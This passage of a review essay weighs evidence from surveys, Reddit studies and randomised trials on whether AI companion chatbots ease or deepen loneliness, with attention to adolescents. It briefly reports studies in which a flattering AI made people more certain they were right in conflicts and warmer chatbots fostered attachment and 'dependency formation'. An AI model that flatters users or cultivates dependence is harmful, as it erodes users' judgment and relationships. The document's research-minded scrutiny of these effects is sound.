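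Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "partner". The researchers also analysed 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 users, and a larger share of companionship-related sessions was again associated with lower well-being. The share of such sessions is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on how users see themselves. But the association doesn't show whether companionship use or lower well-being came first, and the researchers acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

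In that survey, more intensive use of any kind went with *higher* well-being (0.27). This may be partly because the intensity scale includes not only time but also whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, and contented people may be more likely to say yes.

In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users at baseline and 439 of them about a year later. They looked at how intensely people used their chatbots, whether they described them as companions, and how freely they disclosed personal matters to them. The figures below are in standard deviations, and those with well-being as the outcome adjust for well-being at baseline.

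| | Intensity | Companionship | Self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline use and later use | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Baseline use and later well-being | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Later use and later well-being | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.07 (borderline) |
| Later use and later time with people in person | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.15 |

The row linking baseline use to later well-being comes closest to a cross-lagged effect, and none of its figures differs reliably from zero. These figures leave out any effect that works through continued use, because the model holds later use constant. Zhang and colleagues calculate that indirect effect by multiplying how strongly use persisted by the link between later use and well-being at follow-up. For intensity, 0.42 × −0.08 gives −0.03. The paper bases its conclusion that sustained use predicts lower well-being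 on this calculation, but the −0.08 links use and well-being measured in the same survey.

All the evidence for displacement comes from measures of AI use, in-person contact and well-being taken at follow-up. People who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person, and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.15). Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect link of −0.02 between chatbot use and well-being. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only at follow-up, with a single question about the past week. Compensation could therefore produce the same result, if people who have always seen few others use Character.AI for that reason.

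Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing with a simulation. They mixed baseline and follow-up use in varying proportions to represent use at some point during the year, then refitted their models. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as baseline use made up more of the mixture. This could be because recent use affects well-being more than use a year earlier, or because people who feel low in a given month use the app more that month. The simulation can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because its scores come entirely from the two real surveys.

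The study also offers some evidence on dependence: of the 439 people who returned, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using the chatbots. People who had used the app more intensively were more likely to continue, but those who used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than anyone else. If companionship typically made the app hard to leave, we might expect companionship users to quit less often. The study didn't measure whether anyone had tried to stop and failed. It also excluded people in their first month on the app, so it missed anyone who tried Character.AI and quickly lost interest.

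### Who drops out

Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, and losses like this can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that 1,000 people use a companion for a year. Half become one point lonelier and half one point less lonely, so the average doesn't change. The people who became less lonely are busier, and only 20% of them answer the final survey, compared with 50% of the others. The researchers then have data from 100 people who improved and 250 who got worse, and they find that the average user became 0.43 points lonelier.

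The team recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 60% of the original participants were no longer active there a year later. They account for around 700 of the 743 people actually lost. At the first survey, those who returned had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't, had lower well-being and were more likely to be single. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but these averages can't be compared directly because the first includes many happier people who never came back.

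To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on it to the models. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate connection with the outcome. They seem to have used the number of tasks a participant had previously completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who returned. But this number may have its own connection with the outcome, since people who spend their evenings on paid surveys may also see less of their friends. And no correction can recover what happened to the missing participants during the year. If some left Prolific because they had found a job and a busier social life, the study is missing the people whose year went best.

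### Replika users' posts before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, used existing Reddit posts instead of repeat surveys. The researchers identified users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. The matching accounted for how often people posted, which words they used and how much distress their earlier posts expressed.

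The researchers then compared changes, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

The subtraction removes any increase in gloom that all Reddit users shared that year. Software trained on forums about loneliness, depression and suicide classified the posts. Relative to the three comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, the share expressing depression by 1.28 to 1.83 points, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts by 0.61 to 1.39 points.

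These results are some of the most worrying in the literature, and they hold against all three groups. But "before" and "after" refer to a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may have come months after she began using the app. The team also collected each user's entire Reddit history, so the later posts appear to include those in the Replika forums. People discuss loneliness there because it is often why they use Replika, and the software would count those posts even if nobody felt any worse.

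The comparison groups may also bias the estimate. The average change in loneliness language was close to zero (0.03) among Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 in the comparison groups, so much of the gap seems to come from comparison users expressing less loneliness than before. If Replika users would have done the same without the app, the estimate is right. But stable differences between people could distort this design too. If Replika users tend to be lonely people, and the researchers matched them with generally cheerful people who had just had a bad year, the cheerful people would return to normal the next year and the lonely people wouldn't. Replika would then appear to be responsible for the difference.

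Difference-in-differences also can't remove the effect of a shock that hits only one group. The researchers interviewed 18 companion users, and according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, participants often turned to AI during loneliness, grief or a breakup. A recent loss could both lead someone to Replika and make her posts sadder for the rest of the year.

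The Reddit data don't clearly support what Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told the university, that "over time, people stop reaching out". Relative to how often they started discussions, Replika users replied to others less than ChatGPT and voice assistant users, but not less than people who posted about neither. Nobody measured whether the Replika users saw their friends. Aledavood also said, more cautiously, that we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us.

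### The missing studies of adolescents

Nagata and colleagues describe the longitudinal evidence on adolescents as "especially limited" and cite one study of Chinese adolescents, with the same findings as Huang's. Nobody appears to have published a study that tracked under-18s' use of AI companions over three or more waves or through daily diaries. There is therefore no within-person estimate of how a teenager's loneliness or friendships change after she uses a companion more than usual.

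More survey waves would help only if they were close enough together. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 companion users talked once a week to an unfamiliar chatbot. By the third week, their view of it had begun to resemble their view of their own companion. If feelings about a chatbot can shift that fast, a survey every six months will miss most of the process. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends measuring young users often enough to track changes within each person, for example by sending short questions to their phones. It also recommends recording whether they get professional treatment, because a chatbot might delay treatment without worsening any symptoms at first.

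A diary kept over a few weeks could show whether a boy sees less of his friends on the days after he has talked to his companion for longer than usual. It could also show whether he talks to it for longer after a bad day at school, a pattern that surveys months apart can't detect. But if he quarrels with his best friend at lunch, he may spend that evening with the companion and the next day alone, and the diary would make it look as though the companion had kept them apart.

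## What randomised experiments show

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of using a companion from the effect of a quarrel with a friend, which diaries can't do. If researchers toss a coin to decide who uses a companion, people who have just quarrelled with a friend are equally likely to land in either group, so their quarrels can't explain a difference between the groups.

Some experiments give a chatbot to people, most of whom weren't already using one for company, while others take AI away from people who use it every day. Their results may differ, because a chatbot might have little effect in its first month and much more after two years, once its user has stopped asking friends for advice. Parents need the first kind of evidence to decide whether to let a child download a companion, and the second kind to decide whether to delete it.

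### Relief after one conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, provides some of the best evidence that chatbots ease loneliness. In one experiment, adults rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with a stranger, using YouTube, or sitting alone without a device.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
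|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot eased loneliness about as much as the human stranger did. It did nearly 12 points better than sitting alone, but less than 4 points better than YouTube. By a rough calculation, the advantage over YouTube has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance.

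In another experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only rated their loneliness. The chatbot users' loneliness ratings averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. The comparison group's averaged 37 on the second day, 35 on the third and 33 on the fifth. Users therefore seem to have been about as lonely before a session as the comparison group, which suggests that each day's relief had worn off by the next. De Freitas (2026), one of the researchers, also concludes in the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the benefit didn't build up over the week. Brief relief could still matter a great deal to a distressed adolescent, but it doesn't mean that they will be less lonely next month.

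### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, looked for longer-lasting effects in 183 adults aged 18 to 72. They randomly assigned each one to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing Wordle and other word games. Both activities involve typing alone on a device, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of having something that replies.

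Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, family and belonging), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the margin of error is about ±0.3 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

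On days 7 and 14, Replika users said more often that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. It could mean that Replika made people want human company more, or that it reminded them of what they lacked.

The trial also suggests caution about surveys that ask users how a companion has affected them. People who saw Replika as more humanlike rated its effect on their relationships more positively, with a correlation of 0.71 by the end, but their social health scores showed no such pattern. People who like a companion may simply be inclined to credit it with benefits.

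Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued using Replika or playing word games. Among those who replied, 14 of the 65 Replika users (22%) had continued, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%). Only six of the 14 were still using Replika at the time of the follow-up. This is good evidence that most people who try a companion for three weeks don't keep using it, but much weaker evidence about dependence, which may affect only a few users. If 3% of new users became dependent, we would expect about two cases among the 65 Replika users who replied, and there would be a 14% chance of finding none.

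Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues. Every day, 89 people had emotional or social conversations with ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They didn't randomise how heavily participants used the chatbot, although this is the trial people cite most often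 for the dangers of heavy use.

These comparisons can show whether voice or topic matters. With time spent held constant, voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users, with coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.07 and −0.11). People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06). The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and the dependence scale from 1 to 5, so all these effects are small.

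Holding time constant weakens the comparison between voice and text, because voice affected how long people used the chatbot. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, and people who used it for longer tended to end up lonelier. The full effect of giving someone a voice chatbot, including the extra minutes, may therefore be less favourable than the time-adjusted coefficients.

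Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier (0.03), less sociable (−0.05) and more emotionally dependent (0.10), after adjustment for their earlier scores. This is a correlation, because participants chose whether to continue past five minutes, and one averaged nearly 28 minutes. A confounder such as a breakup could therefore explain both the heavier use and the worse scores.

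Across all the groups, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial can't establish whether ChatGPT eased loneliness while displacing human contact, because everyone in it used ChatGPT, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The team also first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any that developed in the first few days.

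### Making the chatbot warmer

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing what makes a companion different from an ordinary chatbot. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomised how much it behaved like a friend. They controlled this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings, confided in the user and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the coldest were formal and distant.

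In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm chatbot became more attached. Averaged over the month, they were 6 points sadder than people with a cold one when each week's conversations ended, and this gap widened over time. They also became about 6 points keener to seek AI company in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, while the warmest setting put some people off.

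None of this made a detectable difference to participants' mental health or social lives. The warm and cold groups ended the month with the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05). On social health, which combined loneliness with contact with friends and family, the warm group scored 0.04 SD higher (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are much narrower than those from the Replika trial and rule out all but small effects of warmth over four weeks.

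The randomised experiments don't show whether a warm chatbot is better than no chatbot. To address that question, Kirk and colleagues used a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, but they didn't randomise who went into which study. They did randomise the topic of conversation, and people who discussed their emotions every day ended up in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who debated British policy. But compared with the group who talked only once, those who discussed their emotions did no worse and those who debated policy did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations had an opportunity cost rather than doing direct harm, which is plausible but relies on the comparison they didn't randomise.

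Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants showed signs of "dependency formation", which they defined as coming to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that giving people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one would lead to one more case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

These are real effects of the chatbot's design, but the category is much broader than dependence. "Wanting" meant sadness when the conversations ended. It rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect only ordinary attachment. The trial couldn't show whether anyone had trouble limiting their use, because the researchers decided how often and how long people talked.

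### A chatbot or another student

The most useful comparison for someone worried about displacement is between a chatbot and a person. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two among 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted daily with another first-year student, chatted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

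Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal, according to the University of British Columbia's press release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but this didn't make them less lonely by the end of the two weeks. That fits the week-long chatbot experiment, in which each session brought relief that didn't last.

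Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the chatbot Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of empathy doesn't explain why Sam worked less well. Students, however, expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and the researchers suspect that caring for someone else helps people feel less lonely. A fellow student can also offer things besides empathy, such as an invitation to a study group, and a third of the students with human partners swapped contact details at the end.

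Petrova and De Freitas both point out that the human partners had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and De Freitas adds that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Either could have biased the result against the chatbot. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to start with, and with around 100 in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from Sam.

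A Chinese trial of severely lonely students had a much more favourable result. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned 120 of them to use Replika or to receive standard psychological support, such as counselling and mental health events. The Replika group was less lonely and less socially anxious after one, three and five months, according to Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. This trial lasted longer than the others here, and its participants were already lonely, which is the problem companions are supposed to solve.

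The Replika study also has the least clear comparison. The Replika students followed a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments. The comparison group had access to services but may have used them very little. The benefit could have come from Replika, from the routine, or from being in the group trying something new. It would be wrong to dismiss the result, since a chatbot might help severely lonely students and do nothing for mildly lonely ones. But to know that Replika was responsible, researchers would need to give the comparison group an equally demanding plan without a chatbot, such as a structured diary.

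### How the comparison group decides the answer

These trials seem to contradict one another largely because they compare chatbots with different things.

| Trial | Compared with | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Sitting alone; YouTube; a stranger | 15 minutes | Much better than sitting alone; about as good as a stranger |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Rating one's loneliness once a day | 1 week | Lower after sessions, with no build-up |
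| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Other versions of ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Slightly lower with voice than text, with time held constant |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the same chatbot | 4 weeks | No detectable difference in social health, which includes loneliness |
| Li and colleagues | A one-sentence journal; another student | 2 weeks | No better than the journal; worse than the student |
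| Lu and Guo, from Hedrih | Standard psychological support | 5 months | Lower with Replika |

Comparing a chatbot with no activity measures the chatbot's effect together with other effects, such as those of the routine, the researchers' attention and the hope of feeling better. Comparing it with journaling or a word game controls for some of these. Comparing it with a person tests whether a chatbot is a good substitute for company, which matters only if the user could have had company instead. In Li's trial, the researchers supplied the other student, but a lonely girl using a companion app at home usually has nobody to arrange company for her.

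The companion's effect on her depends on what she would otherwise have done with the time. Suppose she talks to it for 15 minutes each evening, and that without it she would have watched videos on six evenings out of ten, lain on her bed doing nothing on three, and talked to someone on one. If the results of the 15-minute experiment applied to her, the companion would leave her about 6 points less lonely, on average, at the end of the session. If she would have talked to someone every evening, it would give her no benefit. Over several weeks she might even be worse off, because in Li's trial the benefits of human contact lasted and those of the chatbot didn't.

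No trial can copy this mixture for everyone. Researchers could come closer by offering an AI companion to half of a group, letting the other half live as usual, and recording how both halves spend their evenings.

### Two weeks without AI

An experiment that takes AI away avoids part of this problem, because participants fill the time however they like. Economists have used these deactivation experiments to study Facebook and Instagram. Zhao and colleagues ran one on AI assistants between May and July 2026, with 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone.

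| Outcome | Effect of 14 days off compared with one (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.576 |

People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely and saw others more often. Their emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly. The difference between the groups in time spent socialising was not statistically significant on average, but it grew steadily over the two weeks.

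The effect on loneliness is small. It would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. An effect that is barely large enough for a study to detect is more likely to be overestimated than underestimated.

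Even so, this is the most direct evidence so far that AI use can displace human contact. It provides little evidence about companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. If AI use reduced these people's contact with others, it was probably mostly use for practical tasks. In written comments, nearly 8% of those who stopped described turning to people for help or conversation they would have sought from AI. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

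The effect might be larger for someone who uses a chatbot as a friend, because the chatbot is then a closer substitute for human friends. It might also be smaller, or reversed, if the person has few friends to turn to when the chatbot is blocked. To find out, researchers would have to run the same experiment with people who use AI for company, and block only that use.

Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the amount of daily use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. If so, experiments that give people a chatbot for three weeks would miss much of its effect. But nobody randomised when people started using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from others in many ways.

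### Pay, expectations and people who didn't comply

To join the trial, people had to be willing to give up AI for two weeks in return for $40 a week. This requirement probably excluded many of the people most likely to be dependent, so the results apply to regular users who can go without AI fairly easily.

Among people who completed the final survey, 19% of those assigned to stop for two weeks used AI anyway, despite an $80 bonus for complying. The main estimate rightly includes them, because dropping them would leave a group selected for self-control. If being assigned to stop had no effect on them, the effect on people who did stop would be about 0.10 / 0.81, or 0.12 SD. The researchers may also have missed some cheating, because the extension couldn't detect Gemini use on a phone.

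Trying to stop and failing is one sign of dependence, and a deactivation experiment can observe it directly, whereas a questionnaire relies on people's memory. Some of the 49 people who went back may have done so for another reason, such as a deadline at work, so researchers would need to ask each of them why.

Dropout was uneven too. In the group that stopped using AI for one day, 26% didn't complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the group that stopped for two weeks, perhaps because the one-day group earned a bonus of less than $6. If giving up AI had no effect and the same sort of people dropped out of both groups, the dropouts' loneliness would have to have fallen by 0.85 SD more than that of the people who stayed to create a false effect of 0.10 SD, which seems unlikely. Uneven dropout could still have distorted the result if different sorts of people left each group, for instance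 if those who were miserable without AI dropped out of the two-week group.

Participants' expectations are harder to control for. People who are paid to give up AI can guess that the researchers hope to see them spend more time with friends, so they may report what they think the researchers want or make a special effort to see friends. Asking the comparison group to stop for one day was meant to reduce these "demand effects", but being paid $80 to stop for 14 days is a much stronger cue than being paid $6 to stop for one.

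Two features of the results suggest that demand effects don't fully explain them. Participants didn't report feeling happier, as they probably would have if they were trying to please the researchers. The differences in social contact also grew over the fortnight, whereas a desire to give the expected answer should have been present from the start. Researchers could test this better with phone location data or by asking participants' friends how often they had met.

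The same problem affects experiments that give people a chatbot, because participants always know whether they have one. It is probably least serious in Kirk's trial, where everyone had a chatbot and only its manner differed. It may be most serious in the Chinese trial, as Hedrih notes, because lonely students who spent months on a new treatment had good reason to expect it to work.

Two weeks after the trial ended, participants who had given up AI for 14 days were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 SD. This is slightly puzzling because, although they said they were using AI less, the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Perhaps they had revived friendships that then continued without further effort. The 442 people who answered the follow-up survey may also have been an unusual group, or the result may have been partly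 luck.

### Adolescents and Character.AI

All of these trials recruited adults or university students. Researchers would struggle to justify assigning 14-year-olds to a romantic AI companion for a month to see whether it harms them. Asking teenagers who already use one to stop is easier to defend, provided researchers make sure isolated participants have somebody to talk to. Researchers could adapt Zhao's design for this with parents' consent, although a browser extension would be of little use for phone apps.

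Researchers might instead be able to use a change at Character.AI as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes what some people do for reasons unrelated to their own lives. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by late November, and limit their daily chat time until then. Adolescents who lost their companions this way lost them because of the company's decision, not because they had made new friends or fallen out with old ones.

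The withdrawal affected all of the app's younger users at about the same time, so researchers still need a comparison group. Classmates who had never used Character.AI are a better choice than users aged 18 and 19, who kept their access. The classmates had the same exams and holidays as the younger users, while many of the older users were starting university or work that autumn. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on time with friends, if the two groups had followed similar trends before the withdrawal.

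Many teenagers who lost access to Character.AI may have switched to PolyBuzz or ChatGPT, which would shrink the estimate, as happened in the Pittsburgh internet trial. Others may have kept access by giving a false age. Researchers therefore need to know which apps the teenagers used afterwards.

The teenagers may also have grieved for their characters. De Freitas describes research finding that users' Reddit posts became more negative after Replika removed erotic role-play and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5, with a stronger reaction among Replika users. A survey of teenagers in the first week after the Character.AI withdrawal might therefore find them more distressed, even if they were seeing more of their friends by spring. Researchers would need to measure both distress and time with friends, because distress alone would make the withdrawal look like a mistake and time with friends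 alone would miss a teenager in crisis.

Sample size would also be a problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, a simple comparison needs about 1,570 people in each group. Maheux's logs included only 128 Character.AI users among 6,488 children and teenagers. Measuring the same people before and after would reduce the number needed, but the baseline measurements have to date from autumn 2025 or earlier, so researchers would have to find existing school surveys or device logs that cover the right months.

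Researchers could still study users as they turn 18 and become eligible for open-ended chat again. Most of a teenager's life stays the same in the week of a birthday, so a sudden change in time with friends would most likely be due to the chatbot or the birthday itself. Comparing these users with teenagers who turn 18 without ever having used a companion would show how much of the change was due to the birthday.

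## Whether results from adults apply to adolescents

Most of the evidence on what companions do to people comes from adults, so anyone worried about a 14-year-old has to decide how far it applies to her. Many researchers expect companions to do adolescents more harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adolescents learn how to conduct relationships largely through difficult exchanges with friends, partners and family.
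2. Their self-control is still maturing, so they find it harder to stop doing something rewarding.
3. They more readily treat a chatbot as a person.
4. The same companionship use therefore does an adolescent more harm than an adult.

Besides the three premises, the conclusion requires that companions replace some of those difficult exchanges and that adolescents can't catch up later on what they missed.

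### Learning from difficult conversations

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, has studied teenage couples for about 20 years and has filmed them talking about jealousy. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's recorded panel discussion *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), Ha said that some teenagers forbid a partner to talk to certain people, some deny being jealous, and others talk it through. They try out responses, see how the partner reacts, and form habits that they carry into later relationships. In Ha's data, how teenagers learned to handle conflict and set boundaries was linked to the quality of their later relationships and to their mental health.

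*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) explains why friction with friends might teach adolescents something. An unexpected reaction from a friend prompts a teenager to revise their assumptions and change their behaviour. A boy who mocks a friend's haircut and sees her walk away learns something he wouldn't learn from an AI companion that laughs at all his jokes.

Ha and four co-authors applied this reasoning to AI in a 2026 article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. According to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, they describe two risks. "Relational displacement" occurs when adolescents talk to AI instead of other people, for example by seeking a chatbot's reassurance after an argument with a partner, or asking it for homework help instead of a classmate. "Maladaptive relational learning" occurs when a chatbot's instant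 and constant validation leads them to expect the same from friends and partners. Ha and colleagues argue that such expectations could make adolescents more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems.

These risks need separate tests, because a girl could see her friends as often as ever and still come to resent them for disagreeing with her. To detect the resentment, researchers would have to ask her what she expects of her friends and ask the friends how she treats them.

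Ha's observations support the premise that adolescents learn from conflict, but they can't establish that this learning caused the better relationships. The claims that companions reduce practice with conflict and that the loss is lasting are still theoretical. The ASU News article describes an argument informed by conversations with teenagers and reports no measurements of their social skills, although its headline includes the words "study shows".

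The closest experimental evidence on lost practice comes from mathematics. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a field experiment in which high school students did better on practice problems when they had an AI tutor, but those who used a version resembling ordinary ChatGPT did worse once they lost access. A version that gave hints largely avoided this problem. A companion that tells a boy what to text his girlfriend might get him through one quarrel without teaching him how to handle the next, but nobody has tested that.

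Nagata and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right in a conflict and less willing to accept responsibility. It is unknown whether months of such conversations would change what teenagers expect of their friends.

### Self-control

Neugnot-Cerioli summarises the neuroscience behind the second premise. Brain systems that respond to reward and emotion tend to mature earlier than the prefrontal systems that support impulse control and long-term planning. Adolescents can reason well in neutral situations, but they take more risks when emotions, immediate rewards or other people's reactions are involved, and a conversation with a companion may involve all three.

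This evidence about adolescence is good, but it bears only indirectly on companions. Nagata and colleagues say that immature self-regulation may make adolescents more susceptible to rewarding interactions with AI. They cite a survey in which adolescents who had more trouble with inhibition, emotional control and planning were more likely to use generative AI and found it more useful for schoolwork. But the survey didn't compare adolescents with adults, and using AI for schoolwork doesn't show that they had trouble stopping.

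In the 2026 census by Common Sense Media, 20% of AI users aged 9 to 17 said it would be somewhat or very hard to go without AI for a month, including 4% who said very hard. Among daily users, the figures were 42% and 11%. To find out whether adolescents have less control than adults, researchers would need to ask adults the same question, preferably about using AI for companionship rather than AI in general. They would also need to account for parental limits, which may restrict adolescents' use even if their self-control is weaker than adults'.

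### Treating a chatbot as a person

Researchers have tested the third premise more directly, with mixed results. *The Minds That Matter* found that older children were less willing than younger ones to befriend robots. But in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children's age was unrelated to how much of a mind they attributed to an AI bot. The paper suggests that a bot without a body may blur the line between machine and person, and so weaken or delay the usual decline with age.

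*Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* asked children and adults whether Amazon's voice assistant Alexa seemed like a real person, and found no difference between them. This is weak evidence that the two groups are alike, because the margin of error is wide enough that one group's odds of rating Alexa as more humanlike could be more than four times the other's.

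In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), 1,485 American adults saw a chatbot answer questions about subjects such as cooking and medication. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, rated it as less humanlike and less trustworthy than older participants did. Adding a voice made it seem more human to all age groups equally. The study included no minors and the chatbot didn't offer friendship, but the results give no reason to assume that people humanise chatbots more the younger they are.

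Trust in companions' advice also seems to differ only modestly by age among adolescents. In Robb and Mann's survey, 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted it, compared with 20% of older teenagers, according to BusinessGhana.

These studies may also measure the wrong thing, because people can react to a chatbot as if it were a person while knowing that it isn't. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of 35 studies, calls this "dual consciousness". In the Reddit posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues, knowing that a companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt, obligation or grief. Adults who lost their Soulmate companions grieved too. A better test of the premise would compare how adolescents and adults feel when they lose a companion, whatever they believe it is.

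### Which chatbot 11- to 15-year-olds preferred

The best experiment on how younger adolescents respond to a companion's manner is in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025). The researchers recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. The children and parents all read two short transcripts, in random order, in which a chatbot responds to a student whose group ignored their ideas for a school project.

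One chatbot used a relational style, with language that signals personal warmth and commitment. It told the student that it cared, was proud of them and would always be there to listen. The other used a transparent style, with a more informational tone, and pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings. Both encouraged the student to raise the problem with the group.

Of the 284 children, 27 didn't want to chat with either chatbot and four weren't sure. Among the other 253, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. As a share of all 284, about 60% preferred the relational chatbot and 12% the transparent one.

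Parents were more cautious, but 53% of the 264 in the comparison still chose the relational chatbot, while 29% chose the transparent one and 18% liked both equally. The comparison excludes 19 parents who wanted neither or weren't sure. The paper is inconsistent about whether parents were asked to choose for their child or for themselves. If they were choosing for their child, the gap between parents and children may reflect parental caution rather than a difference in how much the relational style appeals to each group.

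The children also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | below 0.001 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.082 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 0.015 |

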